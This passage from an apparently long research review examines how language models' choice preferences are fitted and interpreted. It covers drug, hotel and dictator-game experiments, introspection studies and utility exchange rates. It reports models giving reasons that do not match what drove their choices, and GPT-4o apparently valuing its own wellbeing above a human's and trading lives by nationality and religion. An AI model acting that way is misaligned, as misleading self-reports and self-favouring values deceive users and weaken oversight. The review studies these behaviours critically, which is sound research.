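Other changes in the prompt also count against the stability of the weights only if they change the model's choices without adding relevant facts. Saying that the user is a student on a tight budget should change the choice of hotel room. Removing the earlier answers from the kidney experiment gave the models no new facts about the patients, but it still changed some of their priorities.

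Cherep, Singh and Maes (2024), in *Superficial Alignment, Subtle Divergence, and Nudge Sensitivity in LLM Decision-Making*, found that prompting language models to explain themselves could also shift the distribution of their choices. Freedman and Toni's request for the most important attribute could have a similar effect. In the 2024 study, the models were also much more susceptible than people to a default option.

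### Why the more repeatable measure was not the more accurate one

Freedman and Toni got more repeatable results from a separate prompt that asks the model to score each attribute difference from 0 to 1 than from asking it for a choice. A program then adds the scores of the attributes that favour drug A, subtracts those that favour drug B, and picks A if the total is zero or more. The attribute with the highest score, leaving out ties, counts as the most important.

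The table compares the two methods. Repeatability is the agreement between two of the twelve results for a problem, and accuracy is how often the most common result matches the fitted choice model.

| Measure | Direct answer | Scoring prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability of choices | 73.3% | 83.8% |
| Repeatability of attributes | 62.4% | 68.7% |
| Accuracy of choices | 87.0% | 73.8% |
| Accuracy of attributes | 57.2% | 56.4% |

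Repeatability depends only on random error, but accuracy also depends on systematic error. If the language model scored every attribute 0.5 every time, the program would always pick the drug that was better on more attributes. Except in ties, it would pick the same drug in all twelve versions, yet this counting rule matched only 63.4 per cent of the direct answers.

The actual scores are more informative than that, but the method still reduces random error in two ways. Adding up several scores cancels out some of their fluctuations, and the program determines which drug each attribute favours, so the language model can't mix up the labels. Neither step corrects systematic errors in the scores. In three of the eight settings, the models gave a positive score to about 88 per cent of the attributes on which the two drugs were equal, although a tie can't decide the choice. The program ignores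 ties, but these scores suggest that the models were partly rating how important an attribute is in general. If they also gave similar scores whether a drug was ahead by one level or two, the totals would often favour the wrong drug.

The comparison also favours the direct answers, because Freedman and Toni fitted the choice model to answers of that kind. Responses to the scoring prompt might reflect a different but equally stable set of priorities. But the direct answers are the right standard for predicting what the language model will choose when asked directly.

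The pattern was similar for GPT-5-mini in the hospital task. Scoring increased the repeatability of its choices from 82.2 to 94.6 per cent, but accuracy fell from 89 to 86 per cent. For Qwen3-14B, repeatability was almost the same with both methods (86.1 and 86.7 per cent), but accuracy fell from 90 to 75 per cent with scoring.

The attributes named in direct answers look less stable than the choices, but much of this instability comes from changes in the choices. A language model that switches from the more effective drug to the safer one should also change its reason. If the models always named an attribute that favoured the chosen drug, two answers could name the same attribute only when they chose the same drug. Answers that agreed on the drug would then also agree on the attribute 85 per cent of the time (62.4 / 73.3).

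### What temperature zero hides

At temperature zero, a model that slightly favours drug A chooses it every time, just like a model that strongly favours it, so repeating the prompt does not show how close the decision was. Ten identical answers then carry no more information than one, and counting them as ten independent observations would make the standard errors about three times too small.

Temperature zero can also make position effects look larger. Suppose the attributes give drug A a lead of 0.3, and position adds 0.5 to whichever drug comes first. At a temperature of 1, the language model chooses A 69 per cent of the time when it comes first and 45 per cent when it comes second. At temperature zero, it always chooses whichever drug comes first. A researcher who used only one order would see the same choice every time.

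In the hotel study, Llama's estimated willingness to pay for a harbour view fell from HK$511 to HK$193 when Reusens and colleagues swapped the order of the rooms, even at temperature zero. Some of the difference may be estimation error, because each fit uses only 240 answers, but repeating the original prompts would not have revealed the difference.

At temperature zero, a model that reasons before answering follows one of many possible lines of reasoning, and a small change in the prompt may lead it to another that ends in a different answer. Ten runs are therefore more informative if each uses a different combination of order and wording than if all ten repeat the same prompt. If researchers randomise and record these combinations, they can include a term in the choice model for each feature that varies.

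## Do the reasons models give match the fitted weights?

In the drug task, the language model has to make a choice and name the attribute that mattered most. If it can accurately report what its choices depend on, this stated driver should usually match the fitted driver, the attribute that contributes most in the fitted choice model. Freedman and Toni found that the two matched in 61.0 per cent of held-out answers across the three main themes (95 per cent confidence interval 59.7 to 62.4).

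The scoring prompt, in which the language model rates each attribute difference, did no better. The highest-scoring attribute was the fitted driver in 61.3 per cent of cases. The two methods are equally good only on average. The table gives the mean over the three themes for each setting.

| Setting | Stated driver matches | Top-scored attribute matches | Choice predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
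| GPT-5-mini, minimal reasoning | 69.5% | 73.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, low reasoning | 78.2% | 72.5% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 47.8% | 42.1% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, low reasoning | 63.5% | 63.9% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking off | 60.3% | 45.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking on | 69.0% | 67.7% | 81.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B, instruct version | 56.3% | 62.8% | 77.1% |
| Ministral-3-14B, reasoning version | 43.6% | 62.7% | 65.3% |

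The last column matters because the fitted driver in this comparison depends on the predicted choice. If the language model picks drug A but the choice model predicts B, the fitted driver is an attribute that favours B, and no sensible reason for picking A can match it. A language model that always named an advantage of the option it chose could therefore match at most 80.4 per cent of the time, which is how often the choice model predicts the choice correctly. The stated driver matched in up to 76 per cent of the correctly predicted choices (61.0 / 80.4), and in up to 91 per cent for GPT-5-mini at low reasoning effort. The scoring prompt doesn't have this limit, because its top attribute can favour either option.

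More reasoning made the stated driver more accurate in all nine comparisons for the GPT-5 models and Qwen3-14B. This may be because a model that has already written out its reasoning can take both the choice and the reason from it. But the reasoning version of Ministral did worse than the instruct version in all three themes.

### Close calls

Some mismatches are hardly disagreements, because two attributes can contribute equally to a choice. With the invented weights from earlier, 1.2 for efficacy and 0.6 for safety, a drug that is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety gets a contribution of 1.2 from each, so a model could reasonably give either as its main reason.

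Freedman and Toni calculated a margin for each answer, the gap between the largest and second-largest contributions towards the option the language model chose. The stated driver differed from the fitted one 42.0 per cent of the time in the quarter of answers with the smallest margins, and 11.0 per cent of the time in the quarter with the largest. For the scoring prompt, the corresponding figures were 55.3 and 18.8 per cent.

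This analysis defines the fitted driver by the actual choice, so a wrongly predicted choice no longer automatically counts as a mismatch. If disagreement in the two middle quarters lies between these extremes, the overall match rate is between 66 and 81 per cent. That is higher than 61.0 per cent and consistent with the estimate of up to 76 per cent.

Clear cases are also easier because the chosen option is more often better on only one attribute. That attribute is then the only sensible reason, and the model can find it just by comparing the two descriptions. With weights like those of Qwen3-14B in the policy theme, the chosen option is better on only one attribute in about a third of predicted choices, and these choices tend to have large margins. If the quarters pool all eight settings, differences between language models may also contribute, because a less noisy model has larger weights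 and therefore larger margins.

Close calls don't explain every mismatch, though. In the 314 mismatches from the occlusion tests, hiding the fitted driver changed the choice more often than hiding the stated one.

### What a fixed answer would score

Naming one of the four attributes at random would match the fitted weights 25 per cent of the time. A language model can exceed that without any information about how it made its decisions, either by always naming the attribute with the largest weight or by naming any attribute on which its chosen option is better.

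Freedman and Toni don't report such baselines, but they publish the weights for two settings, which are enough to estimate them. The figures for the three simple rules below assume that all pairs with a trade-off are equally likely and leave out the intercept.

| Way of naming an attribute | Qwen3-14B, policy | Ministral-3-14B, software |
|---|---|---|
| Always the heaviest attribute | 55% | 52% |
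| Random advantage of the predicted option | 63% | 63% |
| Heaviest advantage of the predicted option | 85% | 87% |
| Language model, all answers | 70.3% | 49.7% |
| Language model, correctly predicted choices | up to 79% | up to 65% |

Always naming reliability would match slightly more often than Ministral's own answers. This comparison puts Ministral at a disadvantage, because a fixed answer isn't penalized when the choice model predicts the wrong option. But even among correctly predicted choices, Ministral does little better than naming an advantage at random. Qwen does clearly better, so its reasons contain some information about the individual case.

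The heaviest-advantage rule selects the highest attribute in a fixed ranking of the four on which the option is better. The ranking comes from the fitted weights, so the comparison favors the rule over the language models. Still, someone who already knew the ranking could identify the fitted driver more often by applying the rule than by asking the model.

In the hospital task, where the driver again depends on the actual choice, the stated driver matched 64.4 per cent of the time for GPT-5-mini and 56.0 per cent for Qwen3-14B. The task has six attributes, which makes these scores more impressive than they would be with four. The scoring prompt reached only 60.0 and 43.3 per cent.

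### Reasons for recommending a hotel

A single word is a crude explanation. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, collected longer ones from twelve language models, ranging from Mixtral 8x7B (2023) to Claude Opus 4.8 (2026). Each prompt described five invented hotels and a traveller (someone on a work trip, a family on a budget, or a couple who care about sustainability). The model had to recommend one hotel and then explain why in one or two sentences.

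Baig and colleagues randomised seven attributes and the order of the hotels, and used 3,024 sets of hotels in the main experiment. They report how much each attribute changes a hotel's chance of being recommended, averaged over everything else, rather than logit weights. An attribute's importance is the gap in this chance between its best and worst levels, divided by the sum of these gaps for all attributes.

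| Change | Effect on chance of recommendation | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Guest rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.6 points | 35.7% |
| Price of $249 instead of $129 | −30.0 points | 33.8% |
| Eco-certification | +11.6 points | 13.1% |
| 2,100 reviews instead of 45 | +8.3 points | 9.4% |
| Listed fifth instead of first | −3.7 points | 4.1% |
| Chain instead of independent hotel | −1.8 points | 2.0% |
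| Latest review 3 days old instead of 11 months | +1.6 points | 1.7% |
| Management responds to reviews | +0.1 points | 0.1% |

They then searched all 35,223 reasons for keywords to count how often each model mentioned each attribute. Every model tended to mention the more important attributes more often, with rank correlations from 0.59 to 0.85 and a median of about 0.69. With eight attributes, a random order reaches 0.64 about one time in twenty, so the lower correlations are weak evidence individually.

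These correlations don't require much self-knowledge either. Most people would guess that rating and price matter most, and a language model could make the same guess. A model could also just list whatever is attractive about the hotel it picked. Nearly two thirds of the recommended hotels had an eco-certificate, compared with half of all hotels, because the certificate makes a recommendation more likely. A model that listed good features would therefore mention eco-certification more often than management responses, which had no detectable effect on its choices.

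List position is an exception: it accounted for 4.1 per cent of importance, but no model mentioned it in more than 0.7 per cent of its reasons. Position had little effect on most of the models, however. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 percentage points, which must account for more than half of the average effect across the twelve models. The omission is serious for that model's users, because they cannot tell from its reasons that a different order might have changed the recommendation.

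People also give inaccurate accounts of why they acted as they did. The best-known work on this is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites it for the finding that people often confabulate, or unknowingly make up, explanations of their own behaviour.

The mismatch is reversed for brand, which appeared in 55 per cent of one model's reasons, although being part of a chain accounted for only 2.0 per cent of importance across the twelve models. Strong effects that cancel out between travellers are unlikely to explain the low figure, because belonging to a chain was worth $0.7 a night for the business traveller, −$5.3 for the family and −$16.5 for the couple. Some of the mentions may describe the hotel ("this independent hotel") without giving its ownership as a reason.

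The models also rarely mentioned the number of reviews, although its importance was 9.4 per cent. The choice of keywords may partly explain this, since "well reviewed" could refer to the rating or to the number of reviews. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of how people rate AI responses, shows how much such measurement choices can matter. People's stated priorities hardly matched their ratings when the study used features of the text to measure the attributes, but they did match when it used other participants' perceptions.

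The importance figures depend on the range of values tested for each hotel feature, so price would have mattered much less if every hotel had cost between $129 and $139. In a repeat test, eight of the eleven models gave the same recommendation all five times for every set of hotels, which is surprisingly consistent at a temperature of 0.7. Baig and Ali work for a travel company, which supplied the computing.

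In one variant of the prompt, the models had to give their reason before their choice. This shifted the attributes' effects by at most 0.8 percentage points, so writing the reason first doesn't seem to have changed what the models based their recommendations on.

### Planting weights as a check

Self-knowledge is hard to test with preferences that anyone could guess. A language model that prefers larger flats may report that preference based only on what most people prefer. The report would be accurate even if the model had no access to what drives its own choices.

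Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, solved this problem by giving the models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters, such as a Macbeth who is buying a flat, and drew five random weights between −100 and 100 for each. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, on 50 choices by each character, without ever stating the weights in the training data. Atkinson and colleagues later used the same design for the Qwen3 models described earlier.

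To check what the models had learned, Plunkett and colleagues had them make 50 new choices for each character and fitted a logistic regression to those choices. The fitted weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

In separate contexts, Plunkett and colleagues showed each model two options and asked how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without asking for a decision. The models therefore couldn't work out the weights from their choices. The researchers averaged ten reports for each character and compared the averages with the fitted weights.

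| Correlation with the fitted weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after further training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports on native preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Reports on native preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The comparison with the original models is necessary because training planted the preferences imperfectly. If a trained model kept some of its ordinary preference for high ceilings, common sense would predict part of its fitted weights. The original models could rely only on common sense, and their reports were almost unrelated to the fitted weights, so guessing can explain very little of the accuracy of the trained models' reports.

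A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29 per cent of the variance in the fitted weights. The fitted weights contain estimation error because each set comes from only 50 choices, so even perfect reports would not reach a correlation of 1. This error may account for some of the unexplained variance.

In a second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. They then swapped the halves and averaged the results. The correlations rose to about 0.75, close to the best result the paper cites for people (about 0.80). The training used the planted weights as the correct answers, not the fitted ones. Models trained on the fitted weights might have improved just by learning to report the common-sense preferences that had survived the planting.

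The third experiment tested native preferences, which the training had not planted. The models chose for 100 new characters, for instance between two breakfast cereals for Jean Valjean, and then reported their weights. Training on reports about the original characters raised the correlation between reported and fitted weights from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues conclude that the training improves the models' general ability to explain their behaviour.

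I think this conclusion is less secure than the others, because a model could again guess its native preferences. The training may also have taught the models how to use the scale. A model that takes the numbers to mean importance might report +80 for noise, even though it prefers quiet flats and the right answer is −80. Training examples with correct signs would fix this mistake and raise the correlation without teaching the model anything new about its preferences. One could test this by comparing the absolute values of the weights, or by checking whether the training also helps one model describe another model's preferences.

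Training a model on reports can also make them accurate without making them depend on what they describe. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained small language models to report numbers from their own processing, such as the activation of a single neuron. After ordinary training, the reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers replaced the number while the model was running, the reports often did not match the new value, because the models had learned to predict the number from other information that usually went with it. Including replaced values in the training largely fixed the problem, but a preference inside a model is much harder to replace than the activation of one neuron. This concern does not apply to the correlations of 0.54 and 0.50, which come from models that were not trained on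 reports.

### Comparing with an outside observer

When researchers have not planted a language model's preferences, they can test whether the model describes itself better than another model describes it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the results of such tests mixed. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. But Song and colleagues found that models' judgements about grammar tracked their own word probabilities no better than those of other models. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own behaviour, although their performance varies by model and task.

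Researchers could make the same comparison in the drug task by showing another language model the two drugs and the choice, and asking which attribute mattered most. If its answers matched the fitted driver just as often, the 61.0 per cent would not be evidence of self-knowledge. The same check could also work for the diagnosis study by Yamin and colleagues, in which the stated seriousness of errors was a poor guide to the models' decisions.

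### Do reports and choices use the same information?

A model may describe its choices accurately without drawing on the process that produced them. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether their models introspected, because training on choices might have given the models a separate tendency to describe those choices correctly. Singh and colleagues likewise note that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring the decision as it happens. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models' awareness of trained tendencies is at least partly introspective, citing a model that could describe its own risk-seeking even though the researchers had created this tendency only by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations.

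Atkinson and colleagues looked inside the network to find out. They call a report faithful if it matches the choices, and grounded if it arises from the process it describes. Early in training, the choices of Qwen3-32B (2025) already followed the planted weights closely, but the correlation between its fitted and reported weights was only 0.25. The correlation later rose to 0.83, although the training included no examples of reports.

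A model can learn to make choices without learning to report on them accurately. Smaller Qwen3 models learned the choices about as well as the 32-billion-parameter model, but their reports were inaccurate. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models were even negatively correlated with their choices, which Atkinson and colleagues can't yet explain.

The difference seems to depend partly on where the network stores the preferences. A language model processes text in a sequence of layers, and the training added a small set of new weights, called an adapter, to each layer. Atkinson and colleagues switched off the adapter layer by layer and found that the later, faithful version of Qwen3-32B relied on layers five or six places earlier than the unfaithful version did. They then trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in Qwen3-14B, which normally failed to report its preferences,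 and its reports became much more accurate. Training only later layers did not help in this way. They hypothesize that the model can report a preference only if the information is available early enough for the parts of the network that put it into words.

To compare choosing and reporting directly, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of small adapters. Both adapters in a pair learned the same new character, but one was added to the early, unfaithful version of Qwen3-32B and the other to the late, faithful version. All the adapters chose well, but only those added to the late version reported accurately. For each adapter, the researchers estimated how much every part contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured the overlap between the two patterns using cosine similarity.

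The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, a difference of 0.26 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36). Contributions to reporting peaked at layer 38 in both groups. Contributions to choosing peaked at layer 38 in the faithful models and at layer 49 in the unfaithful ones.

These contributions are estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues also tested them by intervention. They switched off all but the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task, then measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task remained. Recovering the same share of the effect took 8 to 12 times fewer parts in faithful models than in unfaithful ones. This is direct evidence that the faithful models used more of the same learned information for both choosing and reporting.

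The evidence that this sharing made the reports accurate is weaker. All the faithful models were built on the late version and all the unfaithful ones on the early version, so any other difference between the two versions could have produced the gap. A better test compares characters within one model. For the early version, whose accuracy varied widely across 100 characters, the correlation between overlap and accuracy was only 0.197, with a confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.375. Atkinson and colleagues describe this as preliminary evidence rather than a finding.

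The overlap scores also varied too much to classify an individual model with confidence. A model could describe its preferences correctly through a separate process, so a low score doesn't mean that its report is wrong.

In a partial replication with Gemma 4, the 31-billion-parameter model reported accurately after some training runs but not others, and the small E4B version never did. One of the accurate 31B models also stored its preferences in early layers, which supports the finding about layers, but accuracy did not appear late in training as it had with Qwen3. Atkinson and colleagues did not repeat the comparison of choosing and reporting on Gemma 4. Their method also does not yet apply directly to the drug task, because it measures contributions within an adapter that has learned a known set of preferences, and the models in the drug task have no such adapter.

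## What do the fitted weights show about a model's internal priorities?

Atkinson and colleagues knew which preferences to look for inside the network because they had put them there. Researchers have to infer an ordinary language model's priorities from its choices, and very different processes can lead to the same choices.

Three systems could choose between drugs in different ways and still have identical fitted weights. One predicts how each drug will affect patients and picks the one with the better result. Another predicts which drug a medical textbook would recommend, and a third predicts which answer would please the people who rate its responses. If the systems agree on all 2,025 pairs, no choice model fitted to those choices can distinguish them. They could still behave differently elsewhere, because if the prompt revealed that the raters liked cheap drugs, only the third system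 would have a reason to switch.

### Why good predictions leave the process open

Hoffman had this problem in mind when he called his equations for clinical judgement "paramorphic". The word comes from mineralogy, where two crystals, such as calcite and aragonite, can have the same chemical composition but different structures.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes gave a reason to be careful about the weights too. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he argued that weighted sums often predict well even with crude weights, such as equal ones, provided that each has the right sign. A short calculation shows why. If the attribute differences are uncorrelated and equally variable, the correlation between two weighted sums with weights w and v is

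r = Σ (w × v) / √(Σ w² × Σ v²)

A weighted sum with invented weights of 1.2 for efficacy, 0.6 for safety, 0.5 for durability and 0.4 for adherence has a correlation of 2.7 / √(2.21 × 4) = 0.91 with an equally weighted sum. If the weights are reversed, so that adherence gets 1.2 and efficacy 0.4, the new sum still has a correlation of 1.56 / 2.21 = 0.71 with the original. Two systems with opposite priorities would therefore often agree.

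The drug benchmark is less vulnerable to this problem because every pair involves a trade-off. Its attribute differences have a correlation of about −0.19, as calculated earlier, so the two figures fall to about 0.79 and 0.38. Wrong weights are easier to detect in such data, but even the right weights would fit all three imaginary systems.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made the objection more general in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They describe behaviour as the joint product of a reward, which is what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. Behaviour reveals only the combination. For example, reversing the signs of every weight and of the noise scale σ in the logit formula leaves the ratio d/σ and every choice probability unchanged. But the formula now describes a system that dislikes efficacy and safety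 and tends to pick the drug it likes less.

More data can't rule out this second description. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough either, because this description needs only two extra minus signs, and other wrong descriptions can be simpler than the true one.

It is implausible that GPT-5-mini dislikes effective drugs. Inferring a preference requires an assumption about how competently the system pursues what it wants. If a language model misunderstands the rules of a game or repeats an answer it remembers, a choice model that assumes competence will represent that behavior as a preference, just as it can represent a belief as one.

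### Is a stable pattern enough?

One reply is that a priority is just a stable pattern in what a system does. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a similar view of belief in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* (2025). Freedman and Toni summarise superficialism as attributing beliefs to a system based on how it reliably behaves and is disposed to behave, regardless of how it works inside.

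This answers part of the objection. If two systems would behave identically in every situation, a superficialist has no reason to attribute different priorities to them, and the description with the extra minus signs is just an odd way to describe the same chooser. But the system that predicts patient outcomes and the one that predicts approval have different dispositions, even though they agree on drug pairs. A superficialist can only distinguish them by testing other behaviour, so this view makes the range of tests more important.

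According to Freedman and Toni, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which attributing a belief requires conditions such as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use rather than a single verbal report. These conditions must be adapted somewhat to apply to priorities. Accuracy has no obvious counterpart, because a preference for safety is neither true nor false. Coherence would require the choices to be consistent with one another, uniformity would require the same priorities to appear across subjects, and use would require the model's decisions to draw on an internal representation of those priorities.

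Freedman and Toni's claim about "superficial belief" lies between these positions. They argue that the language models behave as if guided by probabilistic local priorities but have limited ability to report them. The choices are quite coherent, since a weighted sum predicts most of them and packaging symmetry almost never decides one. This is more coherence than we would expect from a system that merely imitated the language of reasons.

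The evidence on uniformity is much weaker. The same kind of formula works in every theme, but Freedman and Toni fit separate weights to each and acknowledge that they haven't shown a connection to wider commitments about the world. They also didn't look for an internal representation, so their experiments can't satisfy the condition of use. Hiding efficacy shows that the model responds to the words about efficacy, as all three imaginary systems would. They conclude that the results are closer to a weak behavioural disposition than to a fully articulated belief.

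### Utilities for states of the world

Mazeika and colleagues make a much stronger claim, that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". They studied 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models from 2023 and 2024. Their choice model has no attributes. Each outcome x, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty, gets its own average utility μ(x) and its own variance σ²(x):

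P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. With 500 outcomes, there are 124,750 possible pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues ask about only some of them. After each fit, they select new pairs in which the two utilities seem close and the outcomes have appeared in few comparisons. They usually sample each prompt ten times.

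The utility model predicted held-out choices better for more capable language models. For the largest ones, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples contained a cycle, and the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its possible results. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is an early test of whether the preferences carry over beyond the choices used to fit the model, although naming a painting is still a choice between outcomes.

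Their most striking results are exchange rates between lives. For each group of people, they fit a curve to the utility of saving N members:

U(N) = a × ln N + b

If groups X and Y have the same a, saving one person in Y is worth as much as saving exp((b(Y) − b(X)) / a) people in X. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also appeared to value its own wellbeing more than that of a middle-class American.

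An exchange rate of ten to one can come from either a strong preference or a very weak one. The rate is ten to one whenever b(Y) − b(X) equals a × ln 10, or about 2.3a. Suppose every outcome has a variance of 1 and the model has to choose between saving one person in X and one in Y. If a is 1, it chooses the person in Y 95 per cent of the time, but if a is 0.1, it does so only 56 per cent of the time. Dividing by a small a inflates the rate, just as dividing by a small price weight inflated the business traveller's willingness to pay for the hotel club.

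Newer models don't necessarily share these values. Zhou and Ackerman used the same fitting method on seven more recent models and published the highest- and lowest-ranked outcomes for each. For DeepSeek V3.2, saving one Christian from terminal illness has a utility of −2.57, and saving 1,000 has a utility of 2.49. If utility rises with the logarithm of the number saved, the slope a is 5.06 / ln 1,000, or 0.73. Saving one Hindu has a utility of −2.87, 0.30 lower than saving one Christian. If the slope is the same for both groups, one Christian is worth exp(0.30 / 0.73), or about 1.5 Hindus. That ratio is still objectionable, but the number of lives affects this model's utilities far more than religion does.

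The finding about self-regard doesn't seem to be general either. Zhou and Ackerman included "artificial intelligence" among the animal species. GLM-5.1 and MiMo V2.5 Pro ranked saving one AI among their three lowest outcomes, next to saving a cockroach.

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities depended on the prompt. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the wording and labels, and placed the questions after long software logs. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities from different versions were highly correlated, so the broad ranking probably doesn't come from one peculiar prompt. But the outcomes range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact, and a correlation over such a range can stay high even if outcomes with similar utilities swap ranks. The exchange rates depend on these small differences, so they need a separate check.

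Forced choice is another weakness. In close comparisons, GPT-4o tended to answer A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B, whichever outcome had that label. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a learned way to express indifference, because the utilities predicted held-out choices much better after averaging over both orders. However, an ordinary position bias would also decide close comparisons, and averaging would still improve the fit because their utility model has no position term. The better fit shows that averaging is useful, but it doesn't show that the models use a letter to express indifference.

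Other researchers have broader doubts about these methods. Mahajan and colleagues found that many models give neutral answers when they can, which a forced choice conceals. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board working paper, cites Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) among researchers who question the reliability of current evaluation methods. Zhou and Ackerman accept that the rankings are coherent but argue that this doesn't show the model will act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest.

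### Do models work harder for the outcomes they prefer?

To test this, Zhou and Ackerman fitted separate utilities for each of their seven models in four areas: people of different religions, people from different countries, animal species and political policies. In all 28 fits, the utilities predicted at least 88.9 per cent of held-out choices, above the preset minimum of 85 per cent.

Some of that accuracy comes from easy questions. In the religion fits, the top three options for every model all saved 1,000 people, and the bottom three all saved one person. Almost any system that prefers saving more lives would be predictable here. Accuracy was lowest for policies, which have no numbers attached, but it still averaged 92.1 per cent.

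Zhou and Ackerman then paired outcomes from the top third of each model's ranking with outcomes from the bottom third. For each pair, the model wrote two entries for the writing competition described earlier. The two prompts differed only in the outcome that a sponsor promised to fund, and both said that the judges would not see this promise. Zhou and Ackerman used 75 pairs for each combination of seven models, four kinds of writing and four areas, which produced 8,400 pairs of texts.

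Three other language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini) compared the texts in both orders and decided by majority vote. More than half of the comparisons were ties, leaving 3,865 with a winner. The table shows how often the first text in each comparison won, excluding ties, next to several control experiments.

| Comparison | Wins for the first | 95 per cent interval |
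|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7 to 53.6 |
| Preferred outcome or help for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7 to 51.4 |
| Direct appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8 to 81.8 |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1 to 65.7 |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7 to 45.3 |

The controls make the null result informative. The appeal for effort improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the preferred outcomes made no significant difference in any of them. Their overall effect was at most 3.6 percentage points above chance (the upper end of its confidence interval), compared with 26.8 points for the appeal. The appeal also lengthened incident reports by 66 words on average, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two.

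Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether larger differences in utility had larger effects. They found no reliable trend, but this test is less conclusive. The odds of winning changed by a factor of 1.03 for each extra unit of difference, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.14. The differences ranged from 0.31 to 4.23, so at the upper limit, the odds would rise by about two thirds over the whole range.

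Among the 10 per cent of comparisons with the largest gaps, the text written for the preferred outcome won 57.3 per cent of the time. If these roughly 387 comparisons were independent, that would be nearly three standard errors above chance. One group in ten can stand out by luck, but we would most expect an effect in this group. A new experiment could use only outcomes from the extremes of each ranking, though Zhou and Ackerman chose thirds to avoid depending on a few unusual outcomes.

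A model could also have preferences without working harder for them. It may not believe that a sponsor will save 1,000 people because of an essay, or it may have learned to give every task the same care, whatever the stakes. The control experiments don't rule out such a habit, because an appeal for effort changes the instructions rather than the stakes. Allowing the models to reason before writing essays made no difference.

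The models did, however, write worse texts when success would fund harmful outcomes, so the stakes can affect quality, at least in this direction. But Zhou and Ackerman chose outcomes that training had probably taught the models to reject, and did not use the fitted utilities to choose them. They removed outright refusals, but the decline might still reflect an aversion to harm or a milder form of refusal. Adding harmful outcomes to each model's ranking would show whether utility predicts the decline.

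Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in choice experiments shouldn't count as evidence of incentives. Their data support this well for writing quality, but preferences may carry over more readily to other behaviour. They cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and patterns of refusal but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A ranking could therefore influence what a model recommends, which would matter to users who rely on its recommendations, without affecting how well it writes.

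### Changing the game and the player

In the Federal Reserve paper, Cook and colleagues ask how easily fitted preferences change. They say that language models don't want anything, and use the word "preferences" to describe regularities in the models' behaviour. They tested ten open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, mainly in the dictator game. In this game, Player A offers Player B a share p of some money. If B accepts, A keeps 1 − p. If B refuses, A keeps everything, so A can get the most money by offering nothing.

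Their random utility model adds penalties for inequality to A's payoff:

V(p) = (1 − p) − α × max(1 − 2p, 0) − β × max(2p − 1, 0)

The weight α measures aversion to having more than B, and β measures aversion to having less. Below an equal split, raising the offer by one percentage point lowers A's payoff by 0.01 and reduces the inequality penalty by 0.02α. The systematic score is therefore highest at an equal split when α is above 0.5, and at an offer of zero when α is below 0.5.

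Cook and colleagues cite a human average equivalent to an α of 0.42. Their estimates imply an α between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the models, but only 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. Gemma 3 never offered anything, so they couldn't estimate its weights.

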